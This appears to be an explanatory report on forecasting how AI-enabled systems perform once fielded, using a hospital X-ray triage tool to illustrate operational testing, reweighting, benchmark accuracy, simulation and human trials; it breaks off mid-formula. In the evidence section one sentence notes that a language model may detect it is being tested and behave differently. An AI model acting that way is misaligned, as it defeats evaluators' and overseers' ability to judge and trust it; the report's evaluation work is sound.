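# Forecasting how an AI-enabled system will behave once fielded: the evidence needed and the claims it supports

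## What has to be forecast before an AI-enabled system is fielded

Forecasting how an AI-enabled system will behave means judging, before it goes into real use, what it will do well, where it will fail and what harm it could cause. An AI-enabled system is a whole system, including its software, hardware and operators, in which at least one part uses AI. Examples include a driverless car, or a chatbot together with its filters and the people who run it. Fielding means putting such a system into real use, which companies that build language models call deployment or release.

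Whoever decides whether to field a system usually has test results, which record how it behaved under test conditions. The decision, however, concerns months or years of use, with inputs nobody selected and operators who took no part in the tests. Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and medical devices long before AI, but AI makes it worse. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), attributes this to the ability buyers want most, which is to respond to situations the designers did not anticipate. Designers cannot list in advance all the responses of a system that has this ability.

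Suppose a hospital group's radiologists read 200,000 chest X-rays a year, in order of arrival. The group is considering buying a tool that analyses each X-ray on arrival and, if it detects an urgent finding such as a collapsed lung, moves that X-ray to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every image. The volume is realistic. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Singapore hospital read 145,063 chest X-rays in twelve months. Products of this kind are also common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared eight for a single condition, blood clots in the lung on CT scans, when Thompson, Fergus and colleagues wrote *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025).

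### The model, the agent and the system in use

The model is only the trained component, which in the X-ray tool is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a score for each finding. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps, such as searching records or sending messages. The fielded system includes everything the service depends on: the X-ray machines, the image archive, the rule that turns a score into a place in the queue, the radiologists and how many of them are on shift. The X-ray tool contains no agent, since a fixed rule reorders the queue. If a later version could book follow-up scans on its own, the hospital would have to forecast the bookings as well as the scores.

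A forecast of how a model will behave is not enough to predict how the whole system will behave. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of automated parking, where a model that recognises objects well does not make the car safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid the obstacles. Access to outside tools or a filter on outputs also changes what a system can do compared with the model alone. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, includes people in the system to be evaluated. One of its basic measures of success is whether the human and AI together do the task better than the human alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the pair. The pair also changes over time. Operators may hand over more work as their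 confidence grows, and each retraining produces a new version that has to be evaluated again.

The boundary of a system is a choice, and it can determine what counts as a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) mostly treats operators and organisations as the environment of a computing system, though it allows for a wider "computer-based system" that includes them. Suppose radiologists grow tired of false alarms and stop opening the flagged X-rays first. The system has failed if it includes the whole reading room, which is what the hospital runs, but not if it includes only the software.

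### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

Dstl defines a test as a check of one specific function against pass/fail criteria, and an evaluation as a combination of several tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. It defines verification as checking a system against its specification, and validation as checking it against what the user needs. For the X-ray tool, verification might establish that the software detects the listed findings at the specified rates. Validation would have to show that patients in danger get a radiologist's attention sooner, which can fail to happen even when the tool meets its specification.

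The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) treats test and evaluation as a single activity. The January 2026 version of its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* defines it as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform, to understand them, improve them and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose.

Other bodies define the same words differently, sometimes with the meanings reversed. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK government departments, "testing" covers the whole system and "evaluation" covers only the model or AI layer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "evaluation" as the broadest term. Its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard, treats testing as one of many evaluation methods, and verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals. These definitions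 are still not settled. NIST again invited comments on them in August 2026, when it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

A supplier who says a product "passed evaluation" may mean a score on stored images or a judgement about how it will perform in a working hospital, so the buyer should ask which. Below, testing means producing data on how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means using test data and other evidence to judge what a system can do, where it fails and what risks it brings in future use.

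### Dependability, capability, risk and exposure

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability first as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and second as the ability to keep failures below the frequency and severity that users can accept. The first definition requires someone to have grounds for the trust, so luck is not enough. The second needs limits that only the user can set, such as how many late reports of collapsed lungs the hospital will tolerate each year, and how late they can be. On this account, a service can fail even when the software meets its specification exactly, if the specification described the job badly.

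The same paper defines fault forecasting as estimating how many faults a system has, how often they will appear and what their consequences will be. The qualitative part is identifying and ranking the ways the system could fail, and the quantitative part is estimating their probabilities. A probability from testing means little unless the test inputs resemble the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the makers intend a system to work and have shown that it does. For example, an X-ray tool's domain might include standing adults but not infants.

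A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions. A limitation is a task or condition where it no longer performs reliably. Developers do not plan every capability, so Xia and colleagues say evaluators of general-purpose models should also look for unplanned and dangerous ones.

Dstl defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of failure and its consequences. Exposure is how much a system is used, and therefore how many opportunities there are for it to fail. If a software fault loses one X-ray in 100,000, a hospital group that takes 200,000 X-rays a year should expect to lose two a year, while a clinic that takes 5,000 should expect to lose one in twenty years, even though the likelihood per image is the same.

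### A forecast holds only under stated conditions

"The tool is 95 per cent accurate" is not yet a forecast of anything. A useful forecast has the form of a conditional probability:

P(outcome | version, users, conditions, period)

In words, it is the chance of an outcome given this version of the system, these users, these conditions of use and this period. A change in any of these four can change that chance.

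Thompson and colleagues, from the FDA and the University of Chicago, studied a hospital that had installed a tool to move CT scans with suspected blood clots in the lung up the queue. For patients who did have clots, they compared the mean time from scan to first report before and after the tool was installed. In working hours it fell by 22 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell by about 3 minutes, from 44.8 to 42.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool and the hospital were the same in both cases, but the workload differed. Exams arrived every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes otherwise, and reordering a queue saves little time when few exams are waiting in it.

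The team also ran a simulation to see whether the savings were predictable. Its inputs were the frequency of the disease, the arrival rate, the reading times, the number of radiologists and the tool's error rates. Clots appeared in 15 per cent of the scans that the tool was meant for, but the simulation had to use their frequency among all the exams in the radiologists' queue, which was only 0.3 per cent. The simulation predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them.

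This result is encouraging, with reservations. The team made the prediction after the event, partly from records of the same period. The measured saving during working hours had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 39 minutes, so many different predictions would have fallen within it. The records did not show how many radiologists were on duty, so the team tried values from two to five. About a third of the original scans were also excluded because their recorded times showed the report finished before the scan. The study supports forecasting from workflow more strongly than it supports any one figure.

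### What the hospital needs to know before switching the tool on

The first things to forecast are how many cases the system will miss and how many false alarms it will raise. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes two settings of one detector for collapsed lung. At the stricter setting, it caught 82 per cent of cases and raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other X-rays. At the more sensitive setting, it caught 95 per cent, with false alarms on 20 per cent. Suppose 2 per cent of the group's X-rays, or 4,000 a year, show a collapsed lung. Each year, the stricter setting would miss 720 of these cases and raise 9,800 false alarms, while the more sensitive setting would miss 200 and raise 39,200.

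The 2 per cent rate of collapsed lungs is an assumption, and the share of flags that are genuine depends heavily on it. At the stricter setting, about a quarter of flags would be genuine. If collapsed lungs were ten times rarer, only 3 in 100 flags from the same detector would be. The Hamburg hospital that supplied the study's data found collapsed lungs in 3.8 per cent of a sample of its X-rays, but its patients were mostly inpatients, so the hospital group has to measure the rate in its own X-rays.

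A shorter average wait can hide longer waits for some patients. In a simulation of the Hamburg queue, Baltruschat and colleagues found that reordering cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes. The longest wait rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes, because the cases that the detector missed went to the back of the queue. The more sensitive setting did not shorten the longest wait, which was 1,293 minutes. A rule that moved any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and added about 3 minutes to the average. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) warns that reordering can also delay people with urgent conditions that no installed tool detects, and that a study confined to a tool's target patients will not reveal that delay. The hospital therefore needs a forecast of waiting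 times for each group of patients, including the groups that the tool was never meant to serve.

The forecast also needs to cover how radiologists will work with the tool, and published figures are a poor guide to what another hospital will see. In the study by Sridharan and colleagues, eight radiologists read 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival and later read the same X-rays again from an AI-ordered list. The mean time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 to 82 minutes. But for the second reading they also had software that drafted the reports, and even normal X-rays were reported far sooner, which reordering alone cannot achieve. A hospital that buys only the reordering therefore cannot use that figure as its forecast. The radiologists also struck out at least one of the AI's findings in 47 per cent of cases, so the finished reports were the joint work of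 radiologists and AI.

Even a correct forecast that AI will speed up X-ray reports may not show whether patients will benefit. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five English hospital trusts. The AI's prioritisation was randomly switched on or off each day. It cut the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance. The team thinks the likely reason is that the hospitals had too little capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the tests that follow. The study does not settle whether faster reports would help patients with a collapsed lung,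 for whom minutes can matter and treatment may be close at hand.

The last group of forecasts concerns events too rare or too new to appear in these figures. The tool may stop working overnight, a faulty X-ray machine may send it flawed images, or a supplier's update may change its scores. The hospital needs a rough estimate of how likely each event is in the first year and what would happen to the queue before anyone noticed.

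### Kinds of evidence

No single method yields all of these forecasts. Dstl distinguishes evidence about how developers built a system from evidence about what the finished product does, and expects an assurance case (a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two) to use both. It also wants evaluators to look for unfavourable evidence, because evaluators who find none have probably not looked hard enough. The MOD wants to combine simulation, test ranges and field trials because it no longer considers realistic live testing of its most complex and adaptive systems practical or affordable within the UK.

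| Kind of evidence | What evaluators can observe | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | How one part performs on chosen inputs, such as the model's misses and false alarms on stored X-rays | How the part behaves inside the hospital's own system, and on inputs unlike the test set |
| Simulation | Many runs of a modelled workflow or environment, including situations too rare or dangerous to stage | Whether the simulated world matches the real one in the respects that matter |
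| Trials with real users | What staff and system do together, and what then happens to patients | Rare failures, other sites, later versions |
| Adversarial tests, in which people try to make the system fail | Failures that determined people can bring about | How often such failures would arise in ordinary use, and which ones the testers missed |
| Hazard analysis, which traces how harm could come about | Combinations of faults, human actions and circumstances that could lead to harm | How likely each combination is, and those that the analysts did not think of |
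| Development records | How developers chose data, made changes and corrected faults | Whether the finished product works |
| Past service | How earlier versions, or the same product elsewhere, have performed | Whether the earlier users and conditions resemble the new ones, and what nobody reported |
| Monitoring in use | Behaviour under the real conditions, as those change | Everything the hospital needed to know beforehand, and outcomes that nobody records |

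Except for monitoring, all of this evidence comes from before the intended use or from a different setting, so each kind needs some reason to think that the behaviour will carry over. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Hardly anyone would throw out a whole row of the table. The disagreement is over what a decision-maker most needs beyond ordinary test results, and five views have developed:

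- Evaluators should test the system on a representative sample of the situations it will meet, because the failure rate in such a sample is the best guide to the failure rate in use.
- A success rate cannot be carried to new tasks until someone has explained it, which means working out what abilities the system has and how much of each a task demands.
- The effort should go into searching for the worst outcomes, since good average performance gives little warning of the rare failures that do most of the harm.
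- Only real use contains the real conditions, so the system should enter service in limited steps while its operators go on gathering evidence and stay ready to withdraw it.
- Since every kind of evidence leaves something open, the decision should rest on an explicit argument that combines many kinds and that outsiders can inspect for gaps.

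## The case for testing a representative sample of use

Operational testers and statisticians hold that the best guide to a system's performance in service is its performance on a representative sample of that use. They give the finished system to typical users, under the conditions of its intended use, and count the outcomes. The reasoning is the same as for an opinion poll. If a hospital picks 400 urgent X-rays at random from last year's files and the tool finds 352 of them, its success rate on all of last year's urgent X-rays is about 88 per cent, give or take 3 points. The hospital can make that estimate without knowing how the neural network works. To use it as a forecast, the hospital also needs next year's cases to resemble last year's.

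Armed forces have long tested representative use as a separate stage. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023), a chapter on US Air Force practice, describes developmental testing as checking whether a system meets its contract, and operational testing as measuring whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it in the environment where they will use it. An X-ray tool could pass developmental testing on the supplier's stored images but fail operational testing because the night shift ignores its flags.

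### Designing an operational test

Much of the detailed guidance comes from the US military. The Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a framework for operational testing in 2024, and the department published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. Neither seems to have a successor, and CDAO still listed its 2024 frameworks online in July 2026. The department's companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), covers machines that act physically without continuous human control.

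Besides this advice, the Department of Defense has binding procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, set out in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. The manual excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, until test procedures for it mature. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered its branches in September 2026 to connect operational evaluations with the automated pipelines that deliver new software.

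For the X-ray tool, an operational test would go roughly as follows.

1. List the tasks. The tool has to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. The staff have to open those images first, overrule bad flags and keep working when the software stops.
2. Choose the outcomes. One is the share of urgent cases that the tool finds, but the hospital cares more about how many minutes pass before a radiologist opens them.
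3. Identify the conditions that could change those outcomes, such as the time of day, the length of the queue and whether the X-ray came from a standard or a portable machine. Staff wheel portable machines to the beds of patients who are too ill to move.
4. Pick the test points, meaning which combinations of conditions to test and how many cases to run in each. Six conditions with three settings apiece make 729 combinations, but about a dozen well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of settings at least once.
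5. Fit a statistical model. Logistic regression, for example, estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the odds that the tool finds an urgent case, and so gives predictions for combinations that nobody tested.
6. Report the results condition by condition, each with its uncertainty.

The test cases must also be new to the people who built the system, since developers can tune a product, even without meaning to, until it does well on images they have seen. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and that the developers never receive. The set must also represent operational use, and the manual suggests checking whether it includes the combinations of features that occur in the field. For example, a set might contain many portable X-rays and many X-rays of children, but no portable X-rays of children.

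Fitting a model is the riskiest of these steps when the system contains AI. The Department of Defense explains in its February guidebook that the usual methods for choosing test points estimate performance between those points by assuming it changes smoothly. That assumption is mostly safe for an aircraft, and engineers know the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. But a trained model's output can change sharply after a tiny change in the input, and usually no theory predicts where. These methods therefore make systems that contain AI look more predictable than they are. The department accepts that the methods may still work for average performance, but asks for a separate search for the worst performance.

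This criticism applies much more to the fitted model than to the sample. A random sample of real cases includes abrupt failures at the rate they occur in use, even if nobody could have predicted them, so the average remains sound. The criticism does weaken any prediction for a combination of conditions that nobody tested. Even a well-drawn sample of ordinary size will also contain few or none of the very rare failures.

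### Operational profiles and reweighting

Suppose the tool finds 96 per cent of urgent cases on standard X-rays and 80 per cent on portable ones, which are often of poorer quality. The supplier tested it on a set in which 90 per cent of the urgent cases came from standard machines. In the hospital group, half of the urgent cases come from standard machines and half from portable ones.

| Type of X-ray | Urgent cases found | Share of urgent cases in the supplier's test | Share of urgent cases in the hospital group |
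|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 90% | 50% |
| Portable | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall success rate | | 94.4% | 88% |

Both overall figures are correct, and they describe the same tool. But if the group has 4,000 urgent cases a year, a buyer who relied on the supplier's figure would expect the tool to miss 224 of them, when it will miss 480.

The last column of the table is a small operational profile. Reweighting means taking the success rate measured in each condition and averaging the rates again, using the shares from real use in place of the shares in the test:

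overall rate = (share of condition 1 × rate in condition 1) + (share of condition 2 × rate in condition 2) + …

For the hospital group, this is 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 80 = 88.

The success rate here is a rate per urgent case, so each type of X-ray must be weighted by its share of urgent cases. Portable X-rays might make up a quarter of the group's 200,000 images. If 4 per cent of those 50,000 show an urgent finding, against 1.3 per cent of the 150,000 standard ones, each type contributes about 2,000 urgent cases. A buyer who mistakenly weighted by share of all X-rays would get a success rate of 92 per cent and expect 320 misses.

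Reweighting also cannot make up for evidence the test didn't gather. Suppose the supplier's test contained 1,000 urgent cases, 900 of them standard X-rays and 100 portable. The margin of error would be about 1.4 points on the 94.4 per cent, but about 4 points on the reweighted 88 per cent, because the 100 portable X-rays now account for half of the estimate. With 500 cases of each type, it would fall to about 2 points. If the test had included no portable X-rays, reweighting would be impossible.

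The method also assumes that the rate within each condition stays the same. If the supplier collected its portable X-rays on new machines and the hospital's machines are fifteen years old, the 80 per cent figure may be wrong there, and adjusting the weights will not reveal the error. The remedy is to split the condition further or to test on the hospital's own images.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

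Language models usually come with a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes two things people take this score to mean: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly those questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance over the wider population of similar questions.

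The best estimate of both may be the same while the uncertainty differs a great deal. Suppose a model always answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 17 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83 per cent, and running the test again would change nothing. A fresh set of 100 similar questions could easily produce 76 or 90, because chance decides how many hard ones it contains. More generally, let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and suppose an evaluator asks n questions K times each. Then the estimate of generalized accuracy has

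variance = (variance of p between questions) / n + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nK)

Asking the same questions more times increases K, which shrinks only the second term, and reducing the first term requires more questions. The first term does not arise for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed.

NIST applied this to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference in generalized accuracy. NIST also fitted a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. This gave narrower margins of error but required more assumptions about the data. It also separated two sources of failure that are combined in an average, which are variation between questions and inconsistency across attempts at the same question.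 A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on both a set of questions about reading simple tables and a set about spotting invalid arguments. Their accuracy varied more from question to question on the tables, while they were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next on the arguments.

NIST also found that, on a benchmark of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. When choosing test conditions, testers who rely on human judgement to divide cases into "easy" and "hard" may therefore misclassify them.

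Generalized accuracy is not enough to forecast how well a system will perform for a particular user. It measures performance on the wider population of questions like those in the benchmark, and a firm's daily work may look nothing like them. The evaluator still needs an operational profile to forecast performance on that work.

How success is measured can change a result as much as the choice of sample. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average was 86 per cent when success required being right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Each of the five solved every family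 at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Some of that fall is arithmetic. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time, independently on each try, will be right four times in a row only 89 per cent of the time. So the 86 per cent is not by itself evidence of a weakness that the single-try score missed. The single-try rate is good enough for someone who can check an answer and ask again, but the 86 per cent is more relevant to a company that chains four steps together with nobody checking, because all four need to be right.

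The 86 per cent figure also does not estimate how these models do in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a lay person. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it does not reliably measure how often users will meet them. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a user who never submits images would probably see a different rate.

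### Combining simulated, range and live trials

Live trials are slow, and some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Defence testers therefore combine three settings. In live testing, real people use the real system, often on a range (a closed area reserved for military trials). In virtual testing, real people operate a simulated system. In constructive testing, both the people and the system are simulated. The Department of Defense instructs testers in its manual to connect the live system to virtual and constructive simulations so that they can safely explore failures and see how the system performs when parts of it are not working.

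The hospital could similarly start with a constructive simulation of the reading room over ten thousand nights, including some when the software stops at 2 a.m. and nobody notices until morning. A dozen radiologists could then work through replayed queues from the nights with the largest simulated delays. Finally, a live trial in one hospital would check whether the delays and the radiologists' behaviour match those seen in the earlier stages.

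Combining the results is harder than running the tests. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that in US defence, different organisations run the contractor, developmental and operational tests, with different aims and degrees of realism. Seif and colleagues want testers to build a single body of evidence from models and trials at several levels of fidelity, meaning how accurately each captures the system and its surroundings.

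One simple way to do this is to estimate performance from many simulated cases, which are easy to produce, and correct the estimate using a few real ones. Suppose engineers make 10,000 simulated portable X-rays by degrading standard ones, and the tool finds 85 per cent of the urgent cases among them. For 200 other patients, the hospital has both a standard and a real portable X-ray from the same day. The tool finds 84 per cent of these patients' urgent cases in simulated portable images made from their standard X-rays, and 80 per cent in the real portable ones. The simulation overstates the tool's detection rate by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 81 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs, so simulating another 10,000 images would barely reduce it.

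The hospital would also use those pairs to validate the simulation. Testers first verify a simulation by checking that the software computes what its designers intended. They then validate it by comparing its results with reality on the same cases. In the military, an official then accredits it for a stated purpose, since a simulation that is good enough for training operators may be useless for predicting misses. Similar average miss rates are weak evidence that a simulation is valid. If the tool misses 20 per cent of cases in both the real and the simulated images, but misses different patients, the simulation has not reproduced the cause of the misses, and its predictions will probably be wrong when conditions change.

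The comparison with real data has to be precise enough for a bad simulation to fail it, and Thompson and colleagues' check of their simulated queue was not that precise. Even a careful comparison is limited because people most want simulations for rare and dangerous conditions, which have the least real data to check against.

### Putting users and workplaces in the test

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that there is not yet a validated way to simulate people working with AI. They also say that the model's own accuracy is a poor substitute for a trial with people, because an AI that is 95 per cent reliable but whose mistakes are hard for operators to fix may do worse in use than one that is 90 per cent reliable and works well with its operators. For example, if operators correct one in five of the first system's errors and seven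 in ten of the second's, the first system and its operators together are right 96 per cent of the time, and the second 97 per cent. Operators can also overrule correct outputs, which testers often forget to count.

The drawback is that such tests are small. Helmer and colleagues expect tens of human participants at best for most systems, whereas a computer can run a model on a million images overnight. Giving each person more cases does not make up for having few people. Suppose radiologists differ in how often they catch the tool's mistakes, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A trial with 20 of them will have a margin of error of more than 4 points on the average radiologist's rate, even if each one reads ten thousand X-rays. The extra X-rays don't show how other radiologists would do, just as repeating the same benchmark questions doesn't show how a model would do on other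 questions.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, which aims to run trials with users on a larger scale. They argue that benchmarks treat differences between users as noise, even though the way people phrase requests, work around a tool or give up on it often decides whether a deployment succeeds. FRAME is building a "testing sandbox", in which large remote panels carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI products and describe what they did. FRAME also plans a "metrics hub" to turn the results into regular indicators of how useful the products are and where they cause extra work.

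*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out a six-stage procedure for such trials, using the example of a school considering a chatbot. Teachers, school leaders and the community first say what worries them, for example that teachers and pupils will defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. Evaluators choose observable behaviour that would reflect this worry, such as whether people still review the content before using it, and design classroom scenarios in which that behaviour could appear. They then run the trials, relate the results to the original worry, report to the school in terms it can act on, and keep monitoring once the chatbot is in use.

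Both proposals correct a real fault in ordinary testing, where the tester usually picks whatever outcome is easiest to score. But they are still only designs, and have not yet been shown to produce better forecasts. The members of a remote panel may also differ from the staff of any given school or hospital as much as a supplier's X-rays differ from the hospital's. NIST is trying a similar mixture in its ARIA programme, which combines tests of the model alone, deliberate attempts at misuse, and field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

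### When nobody knows the profile

All of this seems to assume that somebody knows how the system will be used. A hospital that has taken X-rays for decades can count them. The maker of a new kind of product has no past use to count, and people may use it in ways nobody planned. As the Department of Defense notes in its February guidebook, ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs surprised its developers. A system can also change its own pattern of use. For example, if portable X-rays start to get faster reports, the wards may order more of them.

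Statisticians reply that testers need not promise a single success rate when the mix of uses is unknown. Testers can stratify, which means dividing the possible uses into conditions and testing enough cases in each one, regardless of how common it is. They then report a rate for each condition, and anyone who knows how common the conditions are can calculate the overall rate. For the X-ray tool, if s is the portable share of urgent cases, the overall success rate is 96 − 16s per cent. A hospital that does not know s still knows that the rate lies between 80 and 96 per cent, apart from sampling error. If it needs at least 90 per cent, it can make a portable share of no more than 37.5 per cent a condition of use and check the share every month.

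A predecessor system can sometimes provide a rough profile of use. A company replacing one language model with another has records of what people asked the old one. It may also replay those conversations with the new model, a method called deployment simulation.

Stratified testing answers the objection only for conditions that somebody thought to list, and each added condition needs its own cases. Testing 100 urgent cases in one condition leaves a margin of about 8 percentage points around a rate of 80 per cent, so even this modest precision requires 2,000 urgent cases across twenty conditions. If nobody listed X-rays of patients with metal implants, the system's failures on them are hidden in the averages for standard and portable images. A hospital with an orthopaedic ward would then get a forecast that is too optimistic, and could not tell this from the test report.

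## The case for explaining a system before predicting it

Someone who knew how the X-ray tool reaches its scores might have guessed that metal implants would cause errors, without testing any patients who had them. Researchers who want evaluators to explain a system before predicting its behaviour accept that a random sample gives a sound average for the conditions it came from, but they argue that a forecast about untested conditions also needs a model of which features of a situation the system responds to, and how.

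### Why aircraft tests can be sparse

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument. It was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that studies security questions for the US government. Testers can either try every situation a system will meet, or try some and generalise to the rest. A system that makes complex decisions can meet far too many situations to try them all, so testers have to generalise, and the paper states, "Valid generalization is not possible without a model."

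Engineers know from aerodynamics which factors affect flight, so test pilots can fly an aircraft near the edges of the range where it should be safe. The engineers then infer that it is also safe between those points and unsafe beyond them. The same theory will apply to the next aircraft, but no such theory exists for AI decisions. Two AI systems that do the same job may rely on entirely different information, and neither necessarily uses the information a person would.

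Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close. Both select their targets without an operator. People know that a simple mine responds only to pressure, so they can tell without a trial that it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Testers who do not know what the robot responds to cannot use the same reasoning to work out when it will shoot the wrong person.

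The usual statistics will not reveal this gap. They measure the uncertainty that comes from having few or noisy measurements, but they are based on the assumption that the testers varied the conditions that affect the result. The team's example is a driverless car that learned to drive where the ground rises at the edge of the road, because of a kerb, pavement or bank. The car may find the edge by detecting the rise, and pass every test. On a cliff road the ground does not rise, so the car would drive off while following the same rule it used in the tests. The testers were wrong about what that rule was. More test drives on the original roads would only have narrowed the margin of error around a success rate that does not apply to cliff roads.

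The sample should include cliff roads if the car will use them. But if one road in 10,000 runs along a cliff, a random sample of 1,000 roads has a 90 per cent chance of including none. Finding out how the car detects the edge would reveal the danger even without a cliff road in the sample.

Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to look for behaviour they failed to predict, more than for bad behaviour. Even an unexpected success shows that the testers have misunderstood the system. Porter and colleagues suggest that unpredictable behaviour may cause more trouble in the long run than bad behaviour that someone can explain, because users can plan around a known weakness. If the X-ray tool always misses collapsed lungs in patients with implants, staff can move those patients up the queue themselves, but if it misses one case in fifty for no known reason, they can't tell which patients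 to move. The argument depends on staff recognising the weak cases in time and having another way to handle them.

### Obtaining and checking a decision model

The team's procedure is to obtain, verify, validate and accredit a model of how the system decides, with an early screening to save effort.

1. Obtain the decision model. If engineers built the system from explicit rules, or from separate parts whose inputs and outputs have known meanings, testers can read much of the model from the design. If it is one large neural network, they have to infer the model from data, for example by measuring how much each part of an image affects the output.
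2. Screen it. Experts ask whether this way of deciding could work in the places where the system will go. A car that finds the edge of the road by its painted lines will fail on gravel, and nobody has to stage a trial to know that.
3. Verify it. Testers use the decision model to predict what the system will do, and look for cases where the prediction is wrong.
4. Validate it. They repeat the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions, moving between simulation and live trials.
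5. Accredit it for a stated purpose, as with a simulation. An operator who has to decide quickly whether to use a system needs less detail than a tester does.

Suppose the hospital's testers find that the tool's score for a collapsed lung drops sharply when they cover up the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. They would predict that the tool does badly on patients who have not yet been treated, the ones it is supposed to move up the queue. They could then test it on X-rays taken before treatment. If the tool misses many of these cases, the result supports their explanation that it relies on the drain. If it finds them all, that explanation is wrong and they need a new one.

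Porter and colleagues describe practical obstacles to the procedure. The military programmes they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions, and would not let testers attach instruments to find out. Testers can therefore know almost nothing about a system that its maker understands well.

Machines that act in the physical world add a circular problem. Recorded data cannot show everything a drone would do, because a drone that cannot identify an object may fly closer for a better view. Testers therefore need a simulation, but to check it they must know which features of the world affect the drone's decisions, which is what they wanted to learn from the simulation. The team proposes alternating between simulation and limited live trials, and fielding the riskiest functions in stages.

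### A second model that predicts success

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets a less demanding goal. Evaluators do not need to know how a system works if they can build a second model that predicts whether the system will succeed in each case.

The paper compares six hypothetical driverless cars with the same average score, 62.5 per cent. Car A's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Predicting the results of cars C and D requires knowing both. The successes and failures of cars E and F follow no pattern that a simple predictor can capture. Ordinary testing would rate all six the same. An owner could keep car A off winding roads and car B at home in fog, but nobody could write a similar rule for car E or F.

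In the simplest version of the paper's definition, the second model takes a case i, a system s and a user u, and gives a probability for V, the outcome. The unpredictability of the system is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can achieve:

unpredictability = minimum over permitted predictors of the average of S(forecast of V given i, s, u; actual outcome)

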